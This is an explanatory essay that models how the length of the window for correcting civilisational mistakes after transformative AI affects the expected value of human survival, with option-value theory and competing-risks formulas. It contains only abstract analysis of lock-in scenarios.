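# How the time left for correcting mistakes after transformative AI changes the expected value of human survival

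## The claim that survival keeps options open

The option value of survival is the extra expected value that humanity's continued existence has because later people may learn more and change course. Philosophers who write about existential risk, the risk of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, use the idea to answer doubts about whether preventing human extinction is good. People who expect the future to hold more misery than happiness have reason to doubt this. So do people with a downside-focused view, a moral view on which preventing suffering or other bad outcomes matters much more than creating good ones. The philosophers argue that even these people should want humanity to survive for now, because survivors can investigate the question further.

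The strength of that reply depends on how long survivors will be able to act on what they learn. Several writers think that advanced AI could end that period early. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might let one group or one set of values dominate the world permanently. People might then realize that something had gone badly wrong and be unable to fix it.

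### The premises

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the argument its best-known form. He starts from doubt about ends. People may be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes, so the sensible course is to preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. William MacAskill made a similar case in a 2014 thesis, with extinction as the thing to avoid. Reduced to premises, the argument is this:

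1. People today are unsure what is valuable, and unsure whether humanity's long-run future will be good.
2. Later people may know more about both.
3. Nobody can undo extinction, whereas survivors who come to think their course a bad one can still change it or bring it to an end.
4. So survival is worth more than today's best guess about the future would suggest.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines with no conscious experience replace biological intelligence. Such a world could be rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. An observer would need the right theories of both consciousness and value to recognize it as a failure.

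Premise 2 requires only some chance that later people will have better evidence than people have now, not that they will reach certainty in ethics.

Premise 3 needs a small qualification. Earth should remain habitable to complex life for hundreds of millions of years, so another intelligent species might evolve after humans are gone. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and even less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. A successor species might also lack the qualities that people have reason to value, and nobody would be in a position to choose it.

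The conclusion can hold even for someone who thinks the future will probably go badly, because waiting sacrifices so little. Bostrom points out that a civilisation starting from one planet would take billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually command, so a delay of several million years is brief by comparison. Taking a few centuries to think carefully would be a far shorter delay.

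Suppose, for illustration, that the future has a 40 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth −100, and that extinction is worth zero. Survival is then worth −20, and someone who had to choose today would prefer extinction. Now suppose that later people will find out which future they are in, and can stop the bad one early with negligible loss of value. The good future still contributes 40 and the bad one contributes nothing, so the option to stop raises the value of survival by 60, to +40, and makes survival better than extinction.

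### Stopping a bad course, and redirecting it

In that example, later people only stop. If they instead turned the bad future into the good one, survival would be worth the full 100 and the option would have added 120. Discussions of option value often treat these two achievements as one, although they differ in what they are worth and what they require.

Stopping means ending a bad course or keeping it from growing. Later people might decline to settle space, for instance, or let the population shrink. MacAskill mentions the extreme case, in which humanity allows itself to go extinct. Bostrom writes in a note that humanity would ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia, in case long deliberation favoured a quick end, which he considers fairly unlikely. He adds that the means would benefit only people wise enough not to use them by mistake.

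People who want to redirect a course must know what would be better and have the resources to bring it about. Stopping it may require knowing only that it is worse than nothing, but it also requires nearly everyone to comply. If all but one of the world's powers renounced settling space, the remaining one could still go ahead. Bostrom describes a related danger, that humanity might split into competing factions that nobody could later reunite. He also describes a race in which colonisers burn up resources to get ahead of one another.

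Moral views also rank stopping and redirecting differently. If later people only stop, a great deal is lost on a view that weighs happiness and suffering equally, because the good future never arrives. On a strongly downside-focused view, stopping secures most of what is at stake, and a redirected future that still contained some suffering might be worse than no future.

### Who would do the correcting

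The sharpest criticism of the argument concerns the people who would have to use the option. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, breaks Bostrom's passage into steps. On this reading, people are profoundly unsure of their ultimate aims, so preserving the ability to recognise value and steer by it has great option value. Preventing extinction preserves that ability, so it has great option value too. Rozendal disputes the step from uncertainty to option value. An asset normally has high option value when its owner is unsure whether it will prove useful and could not get it back after losing it. Human civilisation meets both conditions. But the owner must also be able to choose later, in the light of better information, and Rozendal thinks the argument is weakest on this condition.

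Rozendal argues that survival has option value only if future humanity could change course significantly and would want to if the future looked bad. Changing course takes power over the physical world and enough coordination to use it. A humanity that is powerful, coordinated and moved by the general good would meet both conditions, but most people worry about futures in which people or machines have great power and little wisdom, or cannot act together. Nobody in those futures would take up the option. Rozendal concludes that deferring the decision to later generations yields little.

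In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a stand-alone version of the same section, Rozendal credits the objection to people at the Effective Altruism Foundation and to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who had published an estimate of the value of reducing extinction risk the year before.

Rozendal grants that some option value survives the criticism. A wise and capable humanity might still find good reason to expect a bad future, or a small group of altruists might be able to end a bad future without risking something worse. Rozendal regards such cases as marginal, and notes that a small group with the power to end a terrible future could also end a very good one.

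The objection is strong where the danger is malice or indifference, but weaker where it is honest error. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who will grant humanity any future it asks for. He observes that even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could still choose a dismally flawed future that seemed the best one available at the time. These people are able, coordinated and well-meaning, yet they end up in a bad future. If they notice their mistake, they will want to correct it. The builders of a civilisation of unconscious machines might be in the same position for a while, provided that some conscious people were still around to reconsider. The amount of option value therefore depends partly on how many bad futures begin as mistakes, which Rozendal's two questions do not settle.

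Humanity's capacity to correct its mistakes could change over time. One generation might have the ability and the motivation but not know that anything was wrong, and its grandchildren might know but lack the ability. Rozendal asks whether a future version of humanity has the ability and the motivation, as though the answer were fixed.

### Knowledge that comes too late

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the standard account of why this matters. In its example, Jonny has fifty ice-cream cones to sell at a profit of $1 each, and he can reserve a stall by the beach for $10. He will sell every cone if it is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Reserving the stall has an expected value of $15, so without further information he should reserve it. A perfect forecast would let him skip the stall if it were going to rain, which raises the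 expected value to $20, so the forecast is worth $5.

All of the $5 comes from the chance that Jonny will act differently after hearing the forecast. If he is too lazy to reserve the stall whatever he hears, the forecast is worth nothing to him. The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to moral information, meaning anything that ought to change a person's confidence in some basic moral claim. Apart from peace of mind, learning that one has been wrong about what matters is worth something only if one might act differently as a result.

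Their example has no deadline, but suppose Jonny must book the stall by six in the evening. A perfect forecast that reaches him at seven is worthless, because he has already paid. If it has an even chance of reaching him before six, it is worth $2.50. The forecast is as accurate as before and he reasons just as well, but its value has halved because it may arrive too late.

The argument for survival needs the same amendment, which is easier to state with three terms. A trajectory is the broad course civilisation is on, good or bad, and the long-run value it leads to. Correctability means that people living in a bad trajectory can still stop or redirect it. The window is the period after transformative AI during which correctability lasts.

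Extinction would end the time for correcting mistakes, and so could lock-in, an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely because some feature of the world will very probably persist for an extremely long time. A world government could cause lock-in by handing its administration and policing to AI systems. Human officials die, change their minds and sometimes disobey, and regimes have often fallen for such reasons. The AI systems could keep an exact record of the founders' aims, store copies of it in many places, and consult an unaltered copy of the original system in hard cases. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow, and Rozendal adds that rulers who could engineer new minds might never create a rebellious one.

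Lock-in need not be bad. A permanent and effective ban on weapons of mass destruction would count as lock-in, and so would a constitution that guaranteed later generations the power to revise everything else. Lock-in matters for option value only when it prevents people from correcting a bad trajectory.

Two periods therefore begin with transformative AI. The first is the time people take to recognise that their trajectory is bad and correct it, and the second is the time they keep the ability to do so. Premise 2 in the list above concerns the first period. Nothing in the list concerns the second, and premise 3 implicitly assumes that it never ends. MacAskill makes this assumption in the sentence that Rozendal quotes, where he writes that if we survive, we "always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future".

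Bostrom's own version of the claim is more careful. He defines existential catastrophe to include futures that are "irremediably" flawed, meaning that nobody could feasibly put them right, and he advises preventing every existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He also says that humanity must gain greater knowledge, coordination and technological power without corrupting its values, and must avoid irrevocable mistakes in the meantime. Someone who followed this advice would protect the chance to correct mistakes as well as prevent extinction. But Bostrom does not say how long that chance might last, or how much preventing extinction alone is worth if the time is short. His broader rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) criticises this rule, arguing that many actions can substantially influence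 the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk.

Transformative AI could shorten both the time needed to learn which mistakes to correct and the time left to correct them. Rozendal expects the learning to be slow. Every known theory of how to value populations of different sizes has implications that a significant share of ethicists find unacceptable, and there is no sign of agreement. Forecasts of the far future are no more certain. Bostrom, by contrast, expects a technologically mature civilisation to have the advice of superintelligent systems, which might resolve within a few years questions that moral philosophers have debated for centuries. But the same systems could also make a regime permanent within a few years, and it is unclear how much survival would be worth in that case.

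## What economic theory says about options that can expire

The economics of keeping options open grew largely out of questions about land. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot get the valley back. The usual rule was to build if the expected benefits exceeded the expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this rule undervalues leaving the valley alone if people will later know more about what it is worth. Claude Henry published the same result that year.

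Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops in the first period has nothing left to decide in the second. Between the periods the planner learns what the land would be worth developed and what it would be worth preserved. Writing E for an expected value, the result is that

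E[max(develop, preserve)] ≥ max(E[develop], E[preserve])

The left side is the second-period value to a planner who chooses after hearing the news, and the right side is the value to a planner who picks the use with the higher expected value before hearing it. The left side can never be smaller, because a planner who hears the news can ignore it.

Suppose developed land yields 5 now and 60 later. Preserved land yields nothing now, and later yields either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Developing now is worth 65 and preserving for good is worth 50 on average, so the usual rule favours development. But a planner who preserves the land for one period can then develop it if preservation turns out to be worth 0 and keep it if preservation turns out to be worth 100, which yields 80 on average.

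Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, splits a figure like this into two gains. A planner who waited but learned nothing would develop in the second period and get 60, which is 10 more than preserving for good. Learning adds the other 20. The same split applies to the earlier example, in which survival was worth −20 if nobody could stop a bad future and +40 if later people could. Of that gain of 60, 20 needs no learning, since later people could act on today's pessimism and stop, which raises the value from −20 to zero. Extinction now would also bring the value to zero, so someone inclined to prefer it would gain only the other 40 by waiting, all of it from learning.

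Burri (2019), in *The option value of life*, takes from the literature on investment three conditions for a gain of this kind:

1. The decision-maker can postpone the choice.
2. The choice is at least partly irreversible. Someone who could undo it for free would lose nothing by making it now.
3. News will arrive that settles some of the uncertainty, and the decision-maker can still act on it.

Waiting also usually means giving something up, like the 5 the planner loses by not developing at once, and the gain from waiting has to be larger than that loss. For human survival, the condition in doubt is whether people will still be able to act when the new information arrives.

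### Bad news, good news and the last chance to decide

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (a 1980 working paper, published as a journal article in 1983) applied the same reasoning to business. In the model, one investor with one project can commit to it permanently or wait each period, but waiting makes the project more expensive. Bernanke proved that the investor should commit only if the cost of waiting one more period exceeds the probability that the next news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

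Good news doesn't affect this rule, because an investor who has waited can still respond to it by investing. If delay costs 3 and there is a one in five chance of discovering a loss of 20, waiting avoids an expected loss of 4, so the investor should wait. This is true whether the project would earn 50 or 5,000 if things went well, provided the cost of delay stays the same. Economists call this the bad news principle.

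The investor's option eventually expires, and after a final period the project is unavailable or prohibitively expensive. Waiting has no value in that final period, so the investor should commit if the expected return exceeds the cost. Comparing expected values this way is unreliable at every earlier date. Bernanke also notes that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

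For human survival, the irreversible commitment is to end humanity's future. Someone who expects that future to be bad has a reason to hold off only while there will be another chance to decide. At the last chance, that reason disappears and the choice depends on the estimates available then. Unlike Bernanke's investor, who knows when the final period will be, people living after transformative AI arrives might not know when their last chance is, and could pass it without noticing.

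### Burri's model of staying alive

Burri adapts Bernanke's model to a person whose prospects look poor. Here the irreversible act is ending one's life, so Bernanke's bad news principle reverses, and only good news about continued life matters to the decision.

The model has two periods. Continuing through the first brings a net loss, which can be called C, such as a spell of painful treatment. At the start of the second period the person learns how the rest of life will go, and chooses again. With probability p it will be bad, with a loss of B, and with probability 1 − p it will be good, with a gain of A. If stopping counts as zero, continuing is worth

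(1 − p)A − C

Burri uses different symbols and measures both later outcomes as multiples of the first-period loss, but also finds that the person should continue if (1 − p)A is greater than C. The loss B does not appear in this condition because the person stops after bad news, so that loss never happens. Burri calls this the good news principle.

The second choice has a large effect. Suppose C is 2, A is 100 and the chance of a good outcome is one in ten. Continuing is then worth 8, whether the bad outcome would be a loss of 100 or a million. Without the second choice, continuing would be worth −82 if the bad outcome were a loss of 100.

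Burri lists the model's simplifying assumptions: there are only two dates for deciding, stopping costs nothing, future value is not discounted, and the sizes of the good and bad news do not change over time. She thinks most of these are easy to remove. Her list omits the assumption that the second choice will certainly be available, although one of her examples depends on it.

In that example, doctors ask a family whether to put an unresponsive patient on life support. The patient may never wake up. If the patient does wake, severe brain damage is likely, and the resulting life would probably not be worth living, though there is a slim chance of a good recovery. Burri argues that starting life support is most likely in the patient's interest if the patient is not in pain and someone can still end the patient's life later should the recovery go badly. If nobody will be allowed to do so, not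 starting may well be better, even with the same medical outlook, because the family cannot limit the damage.

### A later choice that may not be available

Between the hospital that will certainly allow a later choice and the one that will certainly forbid it lies a range of probabilities. Burri's model does not cover that range, and the extension that follows is made here for illustration. Let s be the probability that, if the outcome is bad, the later choice is still available and someone makes it. Leaving out the first-period cost, the expected value of continuing is

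(1 − p)A − p(1 − s)B

When s is 1, the second term is zero and the good news principle holds. When s is 0, continuing is as irreversible as stopping, and the formula reduces to the ordinary comparison of expected values. The results below assume an even chance of a bad outcome and a gain of 100 from a good one.

| Loss if the outcome is bad (B) | Value at s = 1 | Value at s = 0.9 | Value at s = 0.5 | Break-even s |
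|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | −200 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 50 | −450 | −2,450 | 0.99 |

A 10 per cent chance of losing the later choice makes little difference in the top row, but in the middle row it eliminates the whole value of continuing. People with a downside-focused view belong in the lower rows, since a large B is one way to represent the extra weight they give to bad outcomes. These are the people it is most important to persuade with the argument from option value, but it will persuade them only if they are nearly certain that a bad future could be stopped.

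The option still adds value whenever s is above zero. It adds p × s × B, which is 250 in the middle row at s = 0.5 and raises the value of continuing from −450 to −200. So survival can be worth more than today's best guess suggests even if it is worse than extinction. The fourth premise of the original argument supports only the claim that survival is worth more than that guess.

In the formula, s is the chance of a later choice in bad futures, which may be well below the chance across all futures. Suppose people keep the choice in 90 per cent of futures, but every future in which they lose it is a bad one. Half of all futures are bad, so s is 0.8, and in the middle row the value falls from zero to −50. Severity could matter even more, because a regime that does great harm may also be good at preventing anyone from removing it. Suppose the mildest nine-tenths of bad futures cause a loss of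 100 each and can always be stopped, while the worst tenth cause a loss of 9,100 each and can never be stopped. The average loss is still 1,000 and s is still 0.9, but the value of continuing is −405.

### How far the analogy with investment holds

Fisher's model has one planner and Bernanke's has one investor, and each chooses later by the same standard as now. Having the option can therefore never make them worse off, since, as Traeger notes, they are not obliged to postpone. A civilisation has no single decision-maker. If ten powers must all agree to stop a bad course, and each would do so with an independent probability of 95 per cent, all ten agree only 60 per cent of the time. With B at 1,000, the value of continuing is then about −150. Real governments negotiate, so their decisions would not be independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

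If any one power could stop the course alone, a bad future would almost certainly end, but a good one might be stopped too. If each power had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a good future for a bad one, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them ended a good future. If m is the probability that later people wrongly stop a good future, the gain shrinks to (1 − p)(1 − m)A. Bernanke's investor and Burri's patient never make this mistake, because the news in both models is accurate.

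Later people may also choose by values different from ours. If they do, the theorem that an option cannot have negative value no longer applies, because it assumes that the later choice is the best one by the standards of the person valuing the option. Burri makes the related point that being able to choose later protects individuals poorly against harm from their own future lack of self-control.

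How damaging this is depends on why the values changed. The argument for survival starts from doubt about what is valuable, so later people who disagree with us may have learned something. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) treats uncertainty about future preferences as a powerful motive for conservation. That makes sense for a forest, which future people will use as they see fit, but it is less reassuring to someone who shares Rozendal's worry that later people may not want to change a bad future.

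Investors can use market prices to value an option. In Fisher's example of a firm deciding whether to build a factory, the firm knows today's price for its product, the two prices it might face next period and the interest rate, so it can calculate what waiting is worth. Nobody trades the option to redirect a civilisation, so A, B, p and s all have to come from judgement. Burri has no market price for a single life either, and she leaves out discounting partly because the usual reason for it, that money can earn a return elsewhere, does not apply to the value of a life. Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about B, and so about whether a 95 per cent chance of being able to stop later is ample or far too low.

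Most of these models also allow only an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the planner can choose any level of development between none and full. A civilisation could likewise lose the power to change some features of its course but not others.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 result assumes that information arrives over time, whatever the planner does. The owner of an undeveloped valley, for example, can learn by waiting. With transformative AI, by contrast, much of the evidence about whether the resulting world is going well may come only from living in it.

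## A simple model with a correction rate and a closing rate

The extension of Burri's model used an assumed value for s, the chance that people in a bad future could still choose differently and would do so. To estimate s, we need to estimate how likely people are to correct a bad trajectory before the opportunity closes.

Statisticians call this a competing-risks problem. For example, a patient with prostate cancer may die of the cancer or of something else, and whichever happens first rules out the other. The mathematics below is standard for such problems. Its application to transformative AI is this report's own illustration, not a published finding, and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

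### Which event comes first

The correction rate, c, is the yearly chance that people recognise and correct a bad trajectory while the window is open. The closing rate, k, is the yearly chance that the window closes. I assume for now that both are constant, so a window that has been open for a century is no more likely to close next year than a new one. The mean length of the window, D, is 1/k years. A closing rate of 1 in 50 a year gives a mean of 50 years, although half of such windows would close within about 35 years and just over a third would still be open after 50.

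Now suppose c is 2 per cent a year and k is 10 per cent. In most years neither event happens, and those years make no difference to which comes first. When something finally does happen, it is a correction in 2 cases out of 12. The chance of timely correction, q, is therefore one in six, and in general

q = c/(c + k)

Adding up over time leads to the same place. Events of either kind arrive at the combined rate c + k, so the chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−(c + k)t). The chance that a correction comes in the short interval dt after t is that figure multiplied by c dt. The sum of these chances from the start up to time t is

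[c/(c + k)] × [1 − exp(−(c + k)t)]

In *Competing risks and the clinical community*, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) use this formula for an imaginary trial in which patients may die of one disease or of any other cause. As t grows, the second bracket approaches 1, so the formula approaches c/(c + k).

It is easy to overestimate the chance of correction by ignoring the possibility that the window closes first. At a correction rate of 2 per cent a year, people would have an 86 per cent chance of correcting a bad trajectory within a century if the window never closed, but only a 17 per cent chance if it closed at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Koller and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in 24 of the 50 clinical studies they reviewed from leading journals. Researchers had treated patients who died of something else as if they had merely lost contact with them, which overstates the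 risk of the disease.

Estimating c only from past successes would overestimate it. With these same rates, the corrections that do occur take about eight years on average, because the window closes before the slower ones can happen. If the window never closed, the average would be 50 years.

### A worked example

Suppose that a trajectory is equally likely to be good, worth 100, or bad, worth −120, and that extinction is worth 0. People correct a bad trajectory by stopping it, which also leaves 0. The correction rate is 1 in 50 a year. If nobody could ever correct anything, survival would be worth −10. Stopping a bad trajectory saves 120, and half of all trajectories are bad, so

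expected value of survival = −10 + 60q

The table shows this value for several windows. It also shows how the value changes if nobody can tell for the first 20 years that a trajectory is bad, and if the window lasts exactly the stated time instead of closing at random.

| Window (years) | Chance of timely correction | Value | Value with a 20-year lag | Value if the length is certain, no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
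| 5 | 0.09 | −4.5 | −9.9 | −4.3 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0 | −8.6 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 0.35 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 28 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 45 | 42 | 50 |

Without a lag, survival is better than extinction if the mean window is longer than 10 years, and worse if it is shorter. A five-year window still raises the value of survival from −10 to −4.5.

The break-even window depends on three things: the chance of a good trajectory, the stakes and the correction rate. Write p for the chance that the trajectory starts out good (in Burri's model p was the chance of a bad outcome), A for the value of a good one and B for the loss from a bad one. Then

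break-even window = (1/c) × [(1 − p)B/(pA) − 1]

If the bracket is negative, survival beats extinction even with no window. In the example from the opening section, with a 40 per cent chance of +100 and a 60 per cent chance of −100, the break-even window is 25 years at the same correction rate. If a bad future is as bad as −1,000 and the odds are even, the break-even window is 450 years, and at −10,000 it is nearly 5,000. Someone with a strongly downside-focused view therefore needs the window to last centuries or millennia, while a decade might be enough for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally.

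The expected value also depends on what people do with a correction. If they could turn a bad trajectory into a good one, each correction would gain 220 instead of 120. The expected value would be −10 + 110q, and the break-even window would fall to five years.

### Learning lags, and rates that change

The learning lag, L, is the number of years that must pass before anyone can tell that the trajectory is bad. Nobody corrects anything during the lag, so the window has to survive it, and the chance of that is exp(−kL). A window that is still open at that point has the same prospects as a new one, because the closing rate is constant. So

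q = exp(−kL) × c/(c + k)

In the example, a 20-year lag moves the break-even window from 10 years to about 27. The lag reduces the value of short windows most. It halves the value of a 50-year window, from 20 to 10, but lowers the value of a 500-year window by only about 2 points.

A window can also have a known end, as it would if a treaty or a constitutional provision expired on a certain date. If the window lasts exactly T years, people have T − L years in which to act, and

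q = 1 − exp(−c(T − L))

or zero if T is shorter than L. Without a lag, a certain window is better than a random one with the same mean. A 50-year window is worth 28 if its length is certain and 20 if it is not, because a random window often closes early and the occasional very long one does not make up for that. A lag can reverse the ranking. A window that is certain to last 15 years is useless to people who need 20 to notice the problem, whereas a random window with a mean of 15 years has a 26 per cent chance of still being open when they do.

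Neither rate is likely to stay constant in reality. A government might be easy to remove at first and harder later, or the years just after transformative AI might be the most dangerous ones. For rates c(t) and k(t) that vary over time, the chance of timely correction is

q = ∫₀^∞ c(t) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ [c(u) + k(u)] du) dt

The exponential is the chance that neither event has happened by time t, and the integral adds up the chances of correction at each moment, as before. Medical statisticians use the same expression, for instance in *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients.

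The order of the safe and dangerous periods makes a large difference. If the closing rate is 10 per cent a year for 20 years and zero afterwards, most windows close during the dangerous period, q is 0.24, and survival is worth 4.5. If instead the first 20 years are perfectly safe and the closing rate is 10 per cent a year from then on, q is 0.44 and survival is worth 16.5, even though the danger then never ends. People have 20 years to correct their course before any window can close, and about a third of bad trajectories end in that time. With a 20-year lag before correction can begin, the advantage disappears, since nobody can use the safe years.

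### If AI speeds up both learning and closing

Dividing the top and bottom of c/(c + k) by k shows that q depends only on the ratio of c to k. If AI made people ten times faster at finding and fixing mistakes, but also made windows close ten times faster, the chance of timely correction would not change. The same is true of the general integral if both rates speed up by the same factor at each moment, because everything happens in the same order, only sooner. So neither the hope that superintelligent advisers will settle moral questions in a few years nor the fear that a regime could become permanent in a few years has much bearing on q by itself, because q depends on how much faster one process becomes than the other.

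If both rates rise tenfold, q stays the same only if the lag also shrinks tenfold, from 20 years to 2. But some evidence may take a fixed time to appear. Nobody can observe how a generation raised by machines turns out until it has grown up, however fast the machines think. If both rates rise tenfold from 1 in 50 and the lag stays at 20 years, q falls from 0.34 to less than 0.01, and the value of survival falls from 10 to −9.5.

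The closest published result to this one concerns the speed of technological progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the yearly risk, δ, of a catastrophe that ends human civilisation or permanently destroys its welfare. The probability of surviving to date t is exp(−∫δ dt). The paper then examines whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the risk that such a catastrophe ever happens.

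Whether faster progress lowers the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. If each new technology carries a single risk when people first develop it, progress that only brings the dates forward leaves the total risk unchanged. Closing would behave like this if particular steps in the development of AI each gave someone a chance to seize permanent control. But if the danger comes from living at a certain level of technology, passing through that level quickly is safer. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the cumulative risk (the hazard rate summed over time). If the cumulative risk was 1, the chance of survival rises from 37 to 61 per cent.

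Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the second result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In their counterexample, the yearly risk rises in proportion to technology, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide the risk by (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and civilisation has a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. But safety policy does not have to follow a fixed schedule, and in most of the paper's models a richer society chooses to spend more on safety. In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

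Slowing AI does not guarantee a higher q either. Koller and colleagues imagine a trial in which the yearly death rates are 1 from the disease and 0.5 from other causes. A treatment cuts the first rate by 40 per cent and the second by 20 per cent. Every patient is better off, yet the share who eventually die of other causes rises from 33 to 40 per cent, because fewer die of the disease first. Slowing AI could lower the chance of timely correction in a similar way. If it cut the closing rate by 20 per cent but the correction rate by 40 per cent, that chance would fall from 0.17 to 0.13 in the example with a ten-year window.

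### Uncertainty about the length of the window

Nobody knows the closing rate, and putting the average of several guesses for the mean window into the formula overstates the value of survival. Suppose someone thinks the mean window is equally likely to be 5 years or 495. The chance of timely correction, q, is 0.09 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, so it is 0.50 overall and survival is worth 20, the same as with a mean window of 50 years. Using the average of 250 years would instead give q = 0.83 and a value of 40.

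The average window is misleading because q cannot rise above 1. Lengthening a window from 5 years to 55 raises q from 0.09 to 0.52, but lengthening it from 495 years to 545 adds less than 0.01. Extending an already long window therefore raises the average without adding much to q. For example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that the window never closes and a 90 per cent chance that its mean is five years, the average window is infinite, but q is only 0.18 and survival is worth about 1.

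Averaging the closing rates is no better. Mean windows of 5 and 495 years correspond to closing rates of 20 per cent and 0.2 per cent a year, and their average, about 10 per cent, gives a value of roughly zero. The right method is to calculate q for each guess and then average the results.

Uncertainty about the length of the window can raise the expected value of survival. Someone whose best guess is a ten-year window, but who thinks 2 years and 50 years are equally likely, should put q at 0.27 instead of 0.17, which raises the value of survival from 0 to 6. When the best guess is short, the chance of a much longer window raises q more than the chance of a shorter one lowers it. The reverse holds when the best guess is long.

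The effect is weaker than it is in some estimates of the value of the whole future. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum comment on models with a constant yearly risk, points out that even a low probability of very low long-run risk can produce enormous expected values. Those values have no ceiling, since a future that lasts a thousand times longer may be worth a thousand times more, whereas a longer window can at most ensure that people correct the trajectory.

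The uncertainty partly resolves as time passes. Suppose the window is equally likely to have a mean length of 5 or 495 years. If it is still open after 20 years, the chance that it is the short kind has fallen from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent, and people living then could reasonably expect it to stay open for centuries more. That expectation isn't available to people deciding now, because in half the cases the window would probably close within those 20 years.

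### Good trajectories that go bad

So far only bad trajectories have changed, but good ones can change too. A coup might overthrow a sound constitution, or later people might misread a good future and "correct" it into a worse one, a mistake that Burri's assumption of accurate news rules out. Suppose that while the window is open, good trajectories turn bad at a yearly rate d, and correcting a bad trajectory makes it good. When the window closes, the trajectory stays as it is.

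If the window never closed, the chance of being on a good trajectory at any moment would drift towards c/(c + d), whatever it was at the start. A window that closes cuts the drift short. The chance of ending on a good trajectory is a weighted average of the starting chance p, with weight k/(c + d + k), and the long-run chance c/(c + d), with the remaining weight. This works out as

(c + pk)/(c + d + k)

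A longer window helps only if c/(c + d) is greater than p. In the table, c is 1 in 50 a year and d is 1 in 200, so people correct bad trajectories four times as fast as good ones decay. This makes c/(c + d) equal to 0.8. The values are again 100 for a good trajectory and −120 for a bad one.

| Mean window (years) | Final chance of a good trajectory, p = 0.5 | Value | Final chance, p = 0.9 | Value |
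|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −10 | 0.90 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.53 | −3 | 0.89 | 76 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 27 | 0.84 | 66 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 51 | 0.81 | 58 |

A long window greatly helps people who start with even odds of a good trajectory, but it hurts those who start with a 90 per cent chance. Although the second group corrects mistakes at a much higher rate than it makes them, it is so likely to start on a good trajectory that a long window is more likely to turn a good trajectory bad than a bad one good.

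The value of p is somebody's estimate, and the people most eager to close the window may be the most overconfident. This weakens the apparent argument for closing the window as soon as things seem to be going well. Suppose a group believes that p is 0.9 when it might really be 0.5. Compared with a 500-year window, closing at once gains 20 if p is 0.9 and loses 61 if p is 0.5, so closing is better only if the chance that the group is right is above 75 per cent. The calculation also treats the group's values as beyond question, which nobody is in a position to do, according to premise 1 of the original argument.

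The weight k/(c + d + k) is the share of an increase in p that carries through to the final chance of a good trajectory. With a five-year window, raising p by 10 percentage points raises that final chance by about 9 points. With a 500-year window, it adds less than 1 point, because later corrections and corruption remove most of the difference. The philosopher Christian Tarsney studies a related effect in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a paper on whether people today can predictably improve the far future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the threat to lasting improvements comes from "exogenous nullifying events", which are later events that cancel the difference an action made. In the two-way model, these events are corrections after a bad start and corruption after a good one.

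### Windows that reopen

The model has treated a closed window as permanently closed. But regimes fall, and even a very stable one may have some small yearly chance of ending, which could reopen the window. Medical statisticians handle such cases with states that people can leave. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, a study of fractures, distinguishes transient states such as illness from absorbing states such as death. A closed window that can reopen is a transient state.

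Let r be the yearly chance that a closed window reopens, and go back to the case in which only bad trajectories change. If the future were endless, people would eventually correct every bad trajectory, and closing would cost only delay. While the window is open, closings outnumber corrections by k to c, so it closes k/c times on average before people correct the trajectory. Each closed spell lasts 1/r years. The open spells add up to 1/c years, so the expected time until correction is

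1/c + k/(cr)

With c at 1 in 50, k at 1 in 10 and r at 1 in 1,000, this comes to 50 years in open windows plus five closed periods of 1,000 years each, or 5,050 years in total. How bad that is depends on how long the future lasts. It is about half of a 10,000-year future and about 0.5 per cent of a million-year future.

To put a value on the delay, suppose that the future also has a constant yearly chance h of ending, and that value or harm builds up evenly for as long as it lasts. The effect of reopening is then almost exactly to replace k by

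k × h/(r + h)

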